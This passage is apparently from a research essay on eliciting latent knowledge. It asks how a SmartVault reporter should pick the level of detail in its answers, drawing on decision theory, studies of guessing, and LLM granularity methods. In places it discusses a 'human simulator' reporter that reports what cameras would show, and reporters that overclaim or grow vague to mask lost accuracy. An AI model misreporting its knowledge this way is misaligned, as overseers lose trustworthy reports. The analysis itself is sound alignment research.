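It is even less clear that the view applies to a predictor. Murillo Vargas (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, points out that perception doesn't seem to be question-sensitive, since no question will make a visual illusion go away. The SmartVault's predictor resembles perception in this respect, because only the reporter receives the question and the predictor's state is the same whatever the owner asks. A language model does receive the question as part of its input, so the question can change its activations.

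The proposal for reporters does not depend on any of this. It requires only that a question divides up the possibilities and that a fixed body of information can answer many questions.

### Adding up the cells

The procedure has four steps:

1. Read the partition Q off the question.
2. Assign each of the predictor's histories s′ to the cell of Q that it belongs to.
3. Add up the probabilities of the histories in each cell, given the observation ω.
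4. Put the cells and their totals into words.

If c_Q is the function that does the assigning in step 2, the total for a cell q is

P(q | ω) = the sum of P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω) over all s′ for which c_Q(s′) = q.

This is Christiano's formula with c_Q in place of his map c. The map c sends each of the AI's histories to a complete human history, while c_Q sends it only to a cell of the question. For a yes/no question, c_Q has just two values, so designers don't have to decide how a human would describe the rest of the world.

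In the running example, the predictor assigns probability 0.35 to the pedestal, 0.25 to the robber's van, 0.20 to the warehouse and 0.20 to abroad. For "Is it still in the vault?", the pedestal goes in the "yes" cell and everything else in the "no" cell, so the reporter answers 35%. For "Has it left the country?", only abroad goes in the "yes" cell, so the answer is 20%. If the owner asks both questions together, there are three possible answers: in the vault (0.35), outside the vault but in the country (0.45), and abroad (0.20). The reporter should give these totals and not just its best guess, because the best guess can change with how a question groups the possibilities.

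The procedure copes with feature splitting, because the narrower latents can all go in the same cell, but feature absorption would still cause errors.

### When the question cuts through a cell

Step 2 assumes that each of the predictor's cells fits entirely inside one cell of the question. Suppose instead that the owner asks, "Is it within ten miles?" The pedestal and the van are within ten miles and abroad is not, but the ten-mile line runs through the warehouse, which is a long building.

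The reporter has a probability of 0.20 for the warehouse as a whole. Let t be the share of this that belongs to the near side. The probability that the diamond is within ten miles is then

0.35 + 0.25 + 0.20t = 0.60 + 0.20t,

which is 0.60 if t is 0 and 0.80 if t is 1. Without knowing t, the reporter can say only that the answer lies between 0.60 and 0.80.

An answer of 0.70 assumes that the two ends of the warehouse are equally likely, which may not be part of the predictor's model. A more careful reporter might use a floor plan and answer 0.66 if 30% of the floor is on the near side. But that assumes the diamond is equally likely to be anywhere on the floor. If this assumption comes from what a person would find reasonable, the reporter is acting as a human simulator for part of its answer.

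What the reporter should do depends on why it has no value for t. If the four locations are its own summary of a more detailed model, it should go back and refine the warehouse cell. If 0.15 of the warehouse's 0.20 belongs to positions on the near side, the answer is 0.75, which is the predictor's own number. In Yalcin's model, a person thinks something through in much the same way, by moving to a finer partition until the proposition in question is a union of its cells.

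If the predictor treats the warehouse as a single place, the reporter cannot refine the answer further. It should then say "between 60% and 80%, because the model does not distinguish the two ends of the warehouse". Without that reason, a reader could mistake the range for ordinary uncertainty. If the predictor instead gave 0.10 to each end, it would be uncertain about where in the warehouse the diamond was, but the reporter could still give an exact answer of 0.70.

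A range is often enough. If the owner asks whether the diamond is more likely than not to be within ten miles, the reporter can say yes, because even the low end of the range, 0.60, is more than half. But if the predictor gave a probability of 1 to the diamond being in the warehouse, the range would be from 0 to 1, which is useless by itself. The reporter would do better to say that the diamond is in the warehouse, that the ten-mile line runs through the building, and that the model does not distinguish between the two sides of the line.

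Saying that the model does not make a distinction requires good evidence. Leask and colleagues found that a small dictionary can lack a latent for something that a larger one picks up, so a reporter that reads a dictionary may find no trace of a distinction that the network does make. The reporter could then justifiably say only that it did not find the distinction. Before saying that the model does not make it, designers would want to test whether the predictor's internal states differ between histories on the two sides of the distinction.

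### "Where is it?"

Many questions do not specify their possible answers. In their formal version of ELK, Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every variable a unique name and matching each question to one variable, so "What is the temperature?" refers to a particular variable with a known set of values. But if the owner of the SmartVault asks where the diamond is, its location could be a variable with two values, four or a million.

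In *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, van Rooy (2003) argues that how fine an answer should be depends on the decision it is supposed to help with. He discusses a pair of cases from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg. If Jill is about to step off a plane in Helsinki and a flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is, "Helsinki" is a good answer. If she is about to step out of a taxi in Helsinki and the driver asks the same thing, "Helsinki" suggests that she is lost.

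A decision problem, in his sense, consists of some available actions, the payoff of each action in each possible situation, and the asker's probabilities for those situations. The value of a question Q is how much the asker can expect to gain by learning the answer before choosing:

value of Q = (the sum over cells q of P(q) × the best expected payoff given q) − (the best expected payoff now).

Among the partitions with the highest value, van Rooy picks the coarsest, since further detail would not improve the decision.

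Suppose that the owner has three options, with the following invented payoffs, and shares the predictor's probabilities:

| Action | Pedestal (0.35) | Van (0.25) | Warehouse (0.20) | Abroad (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call the local police | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Call the police abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Without further information, the owner should call the local police, for an expected payoff of 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.20 × 10 = 6.6. Somebody who knew the exact location could always get 10. The partitions compare as follows:

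| Partition | Expected payoff after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| All four locations | 10 | 3.4 |
| Vault / elsewhere in the country / abroad | 10 | 3.4 |
| Vault / outside the vault | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| In the country / abroad | 8.6 | 2.0 |

The three-cell partition is coarser than the full list and just as valuable, so it is the one to use. The van and the warehouse belong together because the owner would call the local police in either case.

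The value formula assumes that the asker will learn which cell is true, but a reporter can usually offer only probabilities. These are enough here because no action's payoff differs between the van and the warehouse, so the owner can calculate every action's expected payoff exactly from 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. This satisfies Hoek's condition for a question to "address" a choice, which is that every action must have a constant payoff within each cell.

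Hoek's condition can require more detail than van Rooy's rule. If calling the local police were worth only 7 when the diamond was in the warehouse, it would still be the best action there, so van Rooy's rule would still merge the warehouse with the van. But an owner who was told only the merged probability of 0.45 could not calculate the expected payoff of calling them, which could be anything from 5.25 to 6.6 (the correct figure is 6.0). That whole range is well above the alternatives, so the owner would still choose correctly, but if the payoffs were closer, the missing detail could lead to a wrong choice. A reporter that gives probabilities should therefore follow Hoek's condition where the two differ.

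Without a decision problem, there is often no way to say which of two partitions is better. Van Rooy cites a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that one partition is at least as valuable as another for every decision problem only if it refines the other or is the same partition. Neither the vault partition nor the country partition refines the other. For the owner who is deciding which police to call, the country partition is worth more. Another owner might only have to decide whether to file an insurance claim, with a payoff of 10 for claiming when the diamond has left the vault or for not claiming when it hasn't, and 0 otherwise. For this owner, the vault partition is worth 3.5 and the country partition is worth nothing, because claiming is the better choice whether or not the diamond is abroad.

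However, a decision problem does not always produce a partition. In another of van Rooy's examples, someone who wants an Italian newspaper can walk to the station or to the palace. If both places sell one, "at the station" and "at the palace" are both satisfactory answers. The two answers overlap, so a reporter that added up their probabilities would double-count the case where both are true. It would have to break the tie or list that case separately.

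The decision can also affect which kind of description is useful, as well as how detailed it should be. Van Rooy points out that the right answer to "Who is Muhammad Ali?" may be to point at a man in the room or to describe a boxer, depending on whether the asker wants to shake his hand or know why he is famous. Likewise, the answer to where the diamond is might be "in the robber's van", which helps someone looking for the van's number plate, or "on the northern ring road", which helps someone setting up a roadblock, but neither is a finer version of the other.

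This requires the reporter to know what the asker is deciding, which van Rooy explicitly assumes. An owner who asks "Where is it?" will not usually supply a payoff table. Sometimes the reporter can instead give an answer that suits every likely purpose. The three-cell answer above would serve both the owner who may call the police and the one who may file a claim, because it also answers the vault question. When the likely purposes are too varied for one short answer, the reporter can ask what the owner needs the location for. Asking takes time, which matters during a robbery, and the reporter's question also needs a suitable scale. "Do you want the country or the street?" leaves out an owner who wants to know which shelf. If the reporter can neither guess the purpose nor ask about it, it needs another rule for choosing how specific to be.

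### Distinctions without words

If the question decides how fine the answer is, the reporter can use only the distinctions that somebody asks about. A person may not ask about a possibility because it hasn't occurred to them, as with the detective and the chauffeur, or because they have no concept for it. Suppose the predictor distinguishes two states of the diamond's mounting, and in one of them a theft will follow within a week. If the owner has no concept for either state, they can't ask which one the mounting is in, and "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" gets the same answer in both.

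Owners can partly get around this by asking about consequences. "Will it still be there next week?" distinguishes the two states without naming them. This fits Christiano's view that events people cannot understand matter only through consequences they can understand. But the owner still has to think to ask about next week.

Decision problems help more here than the wording of questions. They group possibilities by their payoffs, so they can separate two states that the owner has no words for. If the owner would want guards in one state but not the other, the reporter should distinguish them even when answering "Where is it?". It could describe the difference by its effect, as in "on the pedestal, but in a condition that will lead to a theft within a week". Or it could show the owner examples of each state and suggest a name, so that the owner could then ask about the distinction directly.

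But this works only if the reporter can tell which outcomes the owner cares about, including ones the owner has not thought of. A decision problem written by the owner might leave out the theft next week and so merge the two states, and a question that is too coarse can do the same harm. The more the reporter corrects for such gaps, the less the answer's level of detail depends on the question.

### Reading the question is also translation

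The procedure also assumes that the reporter is given the question's cells, but the wording of a question does not specify them as sets of the predictor's histories. If the owner asks "Is it in the warehouse?", the reporter needs a translation map to identify which arrangements of matter in the predictor's model count as being in the warehouse. The question reduces the number of cells that the map needs, but the reporter must still assign histories to each one.

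When the question decides how fine the answer is, many disagreements about translation no longer matter. Two reporters could disagree about how to name every shelf in the warehouse and still give the same answer to a yes/no question about the building. They would differ only on borderline cases. Suppose 0.05 of the probability for the van belongs to histories in which it is parked in the warehouse's loading bay. The answer is then 0.20 if the loading bay doesn't count as part of the warehouse and 0.25 if it does.

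This range has a different cause from the one for the ten-mile line and needs a different remedy. The earlier range arose because the predictor's model was too coarse for the owner's precise words. Here the model has enough detail, but the owner's words are vague, so refining the model would not help. The reporter should ask whether the loading bay counts, or give both numbers and state the assumption behind each.

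Borderline cases are easy to notice, but it is harder to tell when a reporter assigns histories to the wrong cells. The human simulator in effect takes "in the vault" to mean "the camera would show the diamond in the vault". This reading also gives two cells, as the question requires, and nothing else in the question's wording helps the reporter choose between it and the intended reading.

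## How specific should the answer be when the question leaves it open?

When the owner asks where the diamond is and the reporter cannot find out why, it cannot use the question's wording or the owner's decision to determine how specific the answer should be. "On the pedestal" has a probability of 0.35, "in the country" has 0.80 and "somewhere" has 1, so a reporter designed only to avoid errors would always answer "somewhere". Merging possible answers into a broader one never lowers the probability of being right, because the broader answer is true whenever any of the answers it covers is true. But it usually makes the answer less useful, unless the owner would do the same thing in all the merged cases.

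The philosopher Paul Grice described the same conflict in ordinary conversation. His maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, and his maxim of quality is not to say what you believe is false or have too little evidence for. In one of his examples, a man planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives, and his companion replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is too vague for planning a visit, but a companion who doesn't know the town can't be more specific without guessing. The maxims explain why the reply is reasonable, but they don't specify how much risk of error to accept for more detail.

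### How people make the trade

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which people ranked estimates of uncertain quantities by preference. Yaniv and Foster proposed that people trade accuracy against informativeness, and that informativeness depends on the logarithm of an interval's width. On this measure, widening an answer from one year to ten loses as much information as widening it from ten years to a hundred. Predictions based on this measure fitted the participants' evaluations well. Yaniv and Foster give the example of a forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80%, which will probably come true but is too coarse to be useful.

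Yaniv and Foster (1997) suggested that people who make estimates for somebody else's decision often give up accuracy to be more informative. Dorst and Mandelkern use the same idea to question a standard finding about overconfidence. People's estimates are often too narrow, perhaps partly because they are trying to be informative. Similarly, a reporter might answer "on the pedestal" because its designers valued detail highly, even though the predictor is far from certain.

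Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, gave 40 students 40 general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. The students answered each question twice, once with a narrow interval (two years, for the Berlin Wall) and once with a wide one (ten years). They then imagined being expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to give. The narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the wide ones 75%. The students chose the narrow answer for 41% of the questions, and 59% of all their chosen answers were right, so they were not maximising either accuracy or detail. They still chose fairly well, since their narrow answers were right 50% of the time when they chose to give them and only 21% of the time when they gave the wide answer instead.

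In a second experiment, 32 students also estimated the probability that each answer was right. Goldsmith and colleagues could predict 81% of the students' choices from confidence in the narrow answer alone, by assuming that students gave it whenever their confidence passed some threshold. This explanation fitted better than one in which students compared the two answers, multiplying the probability of each by how informative it is. No other model the researchers tried did significantly better than the threshold. But the students were overconfident, especially about detail. They gave their narrow answers an average probability of 45%, and only 28% were right.

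In the third experiment, students earned one shekel for a correct wide answer and lost one for any wrong answer. A correct narrow answer earned two shekels on half the questions and five on the other half. Students gave narrow answers to 19% of the two-shekel questions and 29% of the five-shekel ones, and the threshold that best fitted their choices fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A reporter that gave the most specific answer above the threshold would say "in the country" (0.80) at a threshold of 0.74 and "on the pedestal or in the van" (0.60) at 0.58.

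These thresholds describe what people do and are not a standard for a reporter to meet. The students would have maximised their expected earnings on a five-shekel question by giving the narrow answer whenever it was more than a third as likely to be right as the wide one. Goldsmith and colleagues fitted a rule of this kind to the students' choices and got a ratio of 0.69.

A threshold also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) added a second requirement to the model, that an answer must be informative enough to be worth giving. People who know a fair amount can usually find an answer that meets both requirements, but people who know little may not. In that situation, people often gave an answer they weren't confident in, even though they could make it as coarse as they liked. Being able to say "don't know" let them avoid the conflict. Suppose that a reporter may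 name at most two of the diamond's four possible locations, and its answer needs a probability of at least 0.74. If the two most likely locations total only 0.60, no answer qualifies, so the designers need to let it report that it has no answer.

Giving coarser answers can also hide a loss of information from anyone who measures only accuracy. Goldsmith and colleagues discuss a study by Fisher of people who had watched a film of a robbery. The witnesses' statements were about 90% accurate soon afterwards and still about 90% accurate 40 days later, because the later statements were vaguer. Likewise, a reporter that gets worse at reading the predictor could keep the same accuracy by giving coarser answers.

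### A formula for guesses

Goldsmith's students chose between two intervals, but a reporter may have many possible answers to compare. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, propose a way to score all of them. In their first example, Latif must choose between four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. If somebody asks where Latif will go, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, although its probability is slightly higher than that of "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%). Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that a reasonable guess may include any number of possibilities, but if it includes one, it must also include every possibility that is more probable.

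A listener can therefore use a guess to infer something about possibilities it doesn't mention. If "on the pedestal or in the van" is a reasonable guess, the pedestal and the van are each at least as likely as the warehouse or abroad. Quillien and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that a guess carries information about the whole probability distribution, not just the probability of the answer given.

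The formula that Dorst and Mandelkern prefer is

expected value of an answer = P(answer) × J^(share of complete answers that it rules out).

A false guess is worth 0. A true guess is worth 1 if it rules out no possibilities, and close to J if it rules out nearly all of them. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values information. At J = 1, detail adds no value, so only the guess's probability matters.

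The question about the diamond has four complete answers, so "on the pedestal" rules out three-quarters of them and "on the pedestal or in the van" rules out half. With J = 5, the second answer is worth 0.60 × 5^(1/2) = 0.60 × 2.236, or about 1.34. With J = 10, the first is worth 0.35 × 10^(3/4) = 0.35 × 5.623, or about 1.97. The best answer of each size scores as follows:

| Answer | Probability | Share ruled out | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 10 |
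|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhere | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In the country | 0.80 | 1/4 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| On the pedestal or in the van | 0.60 | 1/2 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 1.90 |
| On the pedestal | 0.35 | 3/4 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.97 |

It is best to say nothing about the location at J = 2, to say "in the country" when J is between about 2.44 and 3.16, to name the pedestal and the van at J = 5, and to name only the pedestal at J = 10. The predictor's probabilities are the same in every column. Dorst and Mandelkern treat every value of J as permissible because they want to explain which guesses are reasonable, not to predict which one a person will make. A designer, however, has to pick a value, and can't determine which one to use from the predictor's probabilities or the rest of its internal state.

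The result also depends on the list of complete answers. Suppose the list splits "abroad" into ten countries, each with a probability of 0.02. There are now 13 complete answers, and "in the country" rules out ten of them instead of one out of four. At J = 5, its value rises to 0.80 × 5^(10/13), or about 2.76, while the value of "on the pedestal or in the van" rises only to about 2.34. The best answer is now "in the country", which is vaguer about the places the owner probably cares about most, because the list became more detailed about places abroad. With no privileged list, J alone doesn't determine how specific the answer will be.

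The best guess also may not correspond to any single concept. "On the pedestal or in the van", for example, joins two places that have little in common. The best answer therefore depends on which descriptions the reporter may use. If it is limited to descriptions such as "in the country", "outside the vault" or a single location, then at J = 5 the best answer is "in the country", at 1.20, slightly ahead of "on the pedestal", at 1.17.

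The formula limits detail only where the predictor is uncertain. If the predictor is certain of the diamond's position to the millimetre, and the list of answers goes down to millimetres, the most precise answer is best for any J above 1. The formula lacks the second half of Grice's maxim, the rule against giving more information than the exchange requires, so a designer would have to limit the list to distinctions somebody might need.

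Linnemann and Azhar (2024) offer a rival account of guessing that also trades accuracy against specificity, but models the trade-off differently. Using another formula could shift the points at which the best answer changes, but the weight given to detail would still have to come from outside the predictor.

### Scoring language models at several scales

Language models face the same choice when they answer factual questions, and they often answer at the wrong level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All the dates were wrong, but the year was right. Ordinary tests compare an answer with a reference answer at one level of detail, so they would have counted "1958" as wrong too.

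Yona and colleagues introduced GRANOLA QA, a test setting in which each question has a list of correct answers from fine to coarse, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England for a person's place of birth. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. A matching answer's informativeness is e^(−λ(i − 1)), where i is its position on the list and λ sets how fast the score falls as answers get coarser. An answer that matches nothing scores 0. The finest answer scores 1, and with λ = 0.5 the next scores about 0.61.

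λ serves a similar purpose to J. If the list runs from "on the pedestal" to "in the country", the coarser answer has the higher expected informativeness when 0.80 × e^(−λ) is greater than 0.35, that is, when λ is below about 0.83.

Yona's team built a set of 12,452 questions in this format by having a language model write coarser versions of known answers. They also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which samples several answers from a model and uses a language model to find what they have in common. For Bils, DRAG should return "1958". If the samples share nothing meaningful, it returns "I don't know".

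In tests on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, giving credit for coarser answers raised measured accuracy by only about 5 percentage points with ordinary decoding, because the model rarely gave such answers. With DRAG, the gain was nearly 20 points. For the medium-sized PaLM 2, all the alternatives to ordinary decoding, including DRAG, cut wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. But with DRAG the model answered "I don't know" to only 7% of questions, compared with 20% for one of the other methods, and it gave correct coarse answers to about 20%, up from 5%. For people and places that few readers look up on Wikipedia, accuracy on exact answers dropped steeply, but accuracy levelled off when coarser answers also counted.

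This doesn't prove that the model knew all those coarser facts, since coarse answers are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could answer "Russia" when asked where someone was born just because the person's name sounds Russian. A reporter that did this would be presenting a general expectation as knowledge about a particular case. For example, a reporter that always answered "in the vault" because most diamonds stay in their vaults would often be right, but it would never detect a robbery.

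### Teaching a model to stop at the year

DRAG needs several samples for every question. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, instead trained four models to answer at the right level directly. They sampled 20 answers to each question about the birth or death of a well-known person, and took the most specific date or place that at least 16 answers agreed on. If the answers agreed on a year but not a day, they trained the model to give the year. If the answers were usable but no value reached 16, they trained it to say that it didn't know. For the other kinds of questions they trained on, they chose the level by testing whether the model could pick out the right answer from 20 alternatives.

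For dates and places, the training target depended on whether the model's samples agreed, not on whether the agreed answer was true. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, this teaches honesty rather than truthfulness, provided that agreement is a good measure of the model's confidence. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it consistently, and the training will reinforce the error.

Ellinger and Groh scored the models' wrong answers −1, no answer 0, and correct answers according to how much uncertainty they removed. For dates, they started from a range of 1,000 years and used logarithms, much as Yaniv and Foster did. A correct day scores 1, and a correct year scores log(1,000)/log(365,000), or about 0.54. When the year is certain, a model should name a day only if the probability that the day is right is above 0.77. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, that threshold would be 0.54.

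Training raised accuracy on dates for all four models, by between 9 percentage points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 42 (the small model LFM2.5-1.2B). The average score also rose. To test whether the models had simply become vaguer about everything, Ellinger and Groh compared them with a baseline that shortened the original model's answers to whichever fixed level scored best on the test. The three smaller models beat this baseline on dates and places, but Ellinger and Groh do not claim the same for the largest, Gemma 4 31B. On questions from other datasets, all four gave coarser answers more often where the original model had been less confident, which is better evidence that they had learned to adapt how specific their answers were.

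A rule that penalises coarse answers is hard to apply when people often disagree about which answer is coarser. Dates have an obvious order from day to century, but most answers do not. When Ellinger and Groh asked two people which of two answers was finer, regardless of whether either was true, they agreed on only 68% of 200 pairs before discussing them. *Granuscore* (2026), by Ellinger and colleagues, introduced an automatic measure of granularity that needs no list of reference answers. The measure's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and adding a word count raised this to 0.48.

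### Backing off with a guarantee

A designer may want to choose a maximum error rate first and then give as much detail as it allows. Conformal methods do this by using questions with known answers to choose a cutoff that should keep the error rate on similar questions below that maximum. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto makes a long answer less specific by deleting doubtful claims. This doesn't help much with a one-fact answer, because deleting the claim leaves nothing.

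*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) replaces the doubtful claim with a vaguer one. The method samples many answers, groups those that mean the same thing and starts with the largest group. It then adds other groups, closest in meaning first. After each addition, a language model writes a claim that covers the enlarged set. The cutoff determines what share of the samples the set must include before the method stops.

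In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a model's most common answer for when Brexit happened is 2020, and its other answers are 2019 and 2016. Their method adds 2019 to the set first, even if 2016 was more common among the samples. Dorst and Mandelkern's rule would forbid this, because the set would include 2019 while leaving out a more probable answer. But "2019 or 2020" is easy to describe as a short period, unlike "2016 or 2020". For the diamond, adding places by distance would produce "in the country" once the set included the pedestal, the van and the warehouse. The method gives up some probability to get a set that people have a phrase for.

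Jiang and colleagues found that the language model writing the vaguer claims often ignored answers it rated as false, unless the researchers described the set of answers as the beliefs of somebody who makes mistakes. A reporter could fail in a similar way by reporting what its language component rates as plausible instead of what the predictor represents. The vaguer claim also doesn't always follow from the more specific one, which is one reason the researchers used a version of the conformal method that doesn't require errors to fall steadily as the cutoff rises.

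Jiang's team report that a 7-billion-parameter model using this approach was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions. The result shows that a model can often be right about something less specific when its best exact answer is wrong. It doesn't show that the smaller model knew more, because the accuracy measure did not penalise vagueness. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which controls the detail of each claim in a longer response, cites a similar finding by Goren and colleagues that rewriting claims more vaguely can work better than deleting them.

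The guarantee is weaker for a SmartVault than for a quiz. It holds across questions like those used to choose the cutoff, not for each question separately. Choosing the cutoff also requires knowing which answers are right, but people cannot check the answers in the cases that matter most for ELK. A cutoff tuned on ordinary days in the vault might allow far too much detail during a kind of theft that nobody has seen before.

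### What the score rewards

If designers train a reporter on accuracy alone, it scores best by being as vague as the test allows. Ellinger and Groh rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Their ranking has a mild form of this problem because "an author" can be a correct answer when the question is who wrote a book, so they included such generic answers as a comparison. If designers instead reward detail without penalising errors, the reporter learns to overclaim.

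Under a version of Ellinger and Groh's score applied to the diamond, changing the penalty for errors can move the best answer from the most specific to the least specific. A correct answer naming k of the four locations scores log(4/k)/log(4), which is 1 for one location, 0.5 for two, about 0.21 for three and 0 for all four. With no penalty for errors, the best answers naming one, two, three and four locations have expected scores of 0.35, 0.30, 0.17 and 0, so the reporter should answer "on the pedestal", even though that will be wrong 65% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the expected scores become −0.30, −0.10, −0.03 and 0, and "somewhere" is best. Naming the pedestal and the van is best only if the penalty is between 0.2 and about 0.67.

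A single penalty also treats all errors alike. If the reporter wrongly says the diamond is on the pedestal, the owner may miss a theft, whereas wrongly saying it is in the van may only waste the police's time. Designers who know how much harm each error does can set the penalties to match, but for that they again need to know what the owner is deciding.

The designers could also separate finding the probabilities from choosing how much to say. They could train the reporter to give a probability for every location on a list, and score it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the probabilities one actually holds. Being vague or exaggerating would then not improve the reporter's expected score. A separate rule, with a threshold or a value of J that the owner can see and change, would turn the probabilities into a short answer. The designers would still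 have to write the list, and they could score the reporter only on cases where somebody knew where the diamond was.

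## Do answers at different scales agree?

An owner who asks exactly where the diamond is may also ask whether it is still in the vault. The reporter might choose a sensible level of detail for each answer, but the owner will also expect the two answers to agree. Whether they agree depends mostly on the kind of answer the reporter gives. Probabilities agree at every scale under fairly mild conditions. Best guesses, plain assertions, predictions about interventions, and counts can conflict even if the reporter reads the predictor perfectly.

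### When the probabilities add up

An answer is scale-invariant if it is the same at every acceptable granularity. For a question with a fixed list of answers, a granularity is acceptable if, within each of its cells, every possibility gives the same answer. The table of four locations is acceptable for "Is it still in the vault?", and so is a table of a million positions in space. The partition into "in the country" and "abroad" is not acceptable, because a diamond in the country could be in the vault or outside it.

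Take a fine level F and a coarse level G, both acceptable for a question Q, where G results from merging cells of F. Three functions connect them:

- m sends each fine cell to the coarse cell that contains it;
- a_F sends each fine cell to an answer;
- a_G sends each coarse cell to an answer.

These functions commute if a_F(f) = a_G(m(f)) for every fine cell f. In other words, going straight from a fine cell to an answer gives the same result as going through the coarse cell. Suppose also that the probability of each coarse cell is the total for the fine cells inside it. The coarse level then gives an answer q the probability

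the sum of P(g) over all g for which a_G(g) = q
= the sum of P(f) over all f for which a_G(m(f)) = q
= the sum of P(f) over all f for which a_F(f) = q,

and the last line is the probability that the fine level gives to q. The first step replaces each coarse cell with its fine cells, and counts each of them once because m puts it in only one coarse cell. The second step uses the fact that the functions commute. If neither of two levels is a coarsening of the other, we can compare each of them with the partition that makes all the distinctions either one makes, so they must also agree with each other.

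In the running example, the four-location table gives the probability that the diamond has left the vault as 0.25 (van) + 0.20 (warehouse) + 0.20 (abroad) = 0.65. The partition into the vault, elsewhere in the country and abroad gives the same probability, 0.45 (elsewhere in the country) + 0.20 (abroad) = 0.65.

The proof is short because its assumptions are strong, and a real reporter could violate any of them. Suppose one level has a separate cell for the warehouse's loading bay, with probability 0.05, and a finer level splits the bay into a front and a back. A reporter trained on the finer level might count both halves as part of the warehouse, while a reporter trained on the coarser level might not count the bay. Every cell fits inside a cell of the question, but the functions don't commute, and the two reporters' probabilities for "in the warehouse" differ by 0.05.

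The assumption about totals can fail if a designer treats dictionaries of different sizes as levels. Because of feature absorption, the broad entries need not be the sums of the narrow ones, so the proof doesn't apply.

When a cell doesn't fit inside the question's cells, the reporter can still give a range, as with the ten-mile line, from the total for the cells wholly inside the answer to the total for all cells that overlap it. For "Is it still in the vault?", the partition into "in the country" and "abroad" gives a range from 0 to 0.80, and the four-location table gives exactly 0.35. Splitting cells can raise the low end of a range or lower the high end, but never the reverse. A coarser level may therefore give a wider range, but that range always contains the finer level's answer.

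A reporter's answers can agree across scales even if the reporter isn't honest. The human simulator's answers also come from a single probability distribution, so they add up across scales just as well.

### Best guesses can reverse

A reporter often has to give one answer instead of a list of probabilities. In that case, the honest answer as Friedl and colleagues define it is the system's most probable one. Formally, an answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest when

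P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the system observes)

for every possible value ŷ, where P is the system's own probability. If several values tie, any of them is honest.

Suppose the reporter gets two questions about the diamond. "Where exactly is it?" concerns a variable with four values, and the most probable is the pedestal, at 0.35. "Is it still in the vault?" concerns a variable with two values, and the more probable is "no", at 0.65. The reporter answers "on the pedestal" to the first and "no" to the second. Both answers are honest by this definition, but they can't both be true, since the pedestal is in the vault.

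This reversal follows from applying the definition, but Friedl and colleagues don't state it. They assume that the system and its questioners share the same variables, which doesn't prevent the conflict because both diamond variables could be among those shared. The conflict arises because the definition treats each variable separately. If the owner asked both questions as one, the most probable pair of answers would be "on the pedestal" and "yes". That would remove the conflict, but the owner would no longer be warned that the diamond has probably gone.

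The reversal gets worse as the list of places outside the vault gets longer. Suppose the pedestal has probability p and the rest is spread evenly over n other places. The pedestal is the best guess whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n, which simplifies to p > 1/(n + 1). With 99 other places, a probability of 0.02 is enough. The reporter would then name the pedestal even though the predictor assigned a 98% probability to theft, because that 98% is divided among 99 places.

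The best guesses at two scales agree whenever one cell of the fine level has a probability above one-half, because any coarser cell that contains it must also have a probability above one-half. In their most encouraging result, Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough system's honest answers are always true if its observations are sufficient to identify the right value. The condition holds there because the system eventually gives the right value a probability above one-half. Reversals therefore arise when the observations leave real doubt, as they might during an unusual theft. Whether the condition holds also depends on the list of cells. A predictor that gave the pedestal a probability of 0.90 might give no single square millimetre of it more than 0.01.

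If a reporter works down from broad questions to narrow ones to avoid reversals, its answers will be consistent, but it may not select the most probable place. For example, it might first answer that the diamond is outside the vault (0.65) and then select the most probable place outside, the van. The van has a probability of only 0.25, less than the pedestal's 0.35. The result also depends on which broad question comes first. If the reporter first answers that the diamond is in the country (0.80) and then selects the most probable of the three places there, it selects the pedestal.

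### Distances, averages and medians

Continuous quantities make the problem more obvious because they don't come with a list of possible answers. Suppose a robber is driving away with the diamond, and the predictor's probability for the distance travelled falls off exponentially with an average of 10 miles. If the reporter divides the distance into one-mile stretches, the most probable stretch is the first, at about 9.5%. If it uses stretches that double in length (1 to 2 miles, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on), the most probable is 8 to 16 miles, at about 24.7%. The reporter would answer "less than a mile" using the first division and "between 8 and 16 miles" using the second, so the answers differ in more than precision.

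The median does better here. It is the distance the robber is as likely as not to have exceeded, about 6.9 miles in this example. With one-mile stretches the reporter would give it as "between 6 and 7 miles", and with doubling stretches as "between 4 and 8 miles", which is coarser but consistent. The answers always agree if every cell is an unbroken stretch, because the median stays inside its stretch when that stretch is merged with its neighbours. But places such as a van and a warehouse have no natural order, so they have no median.

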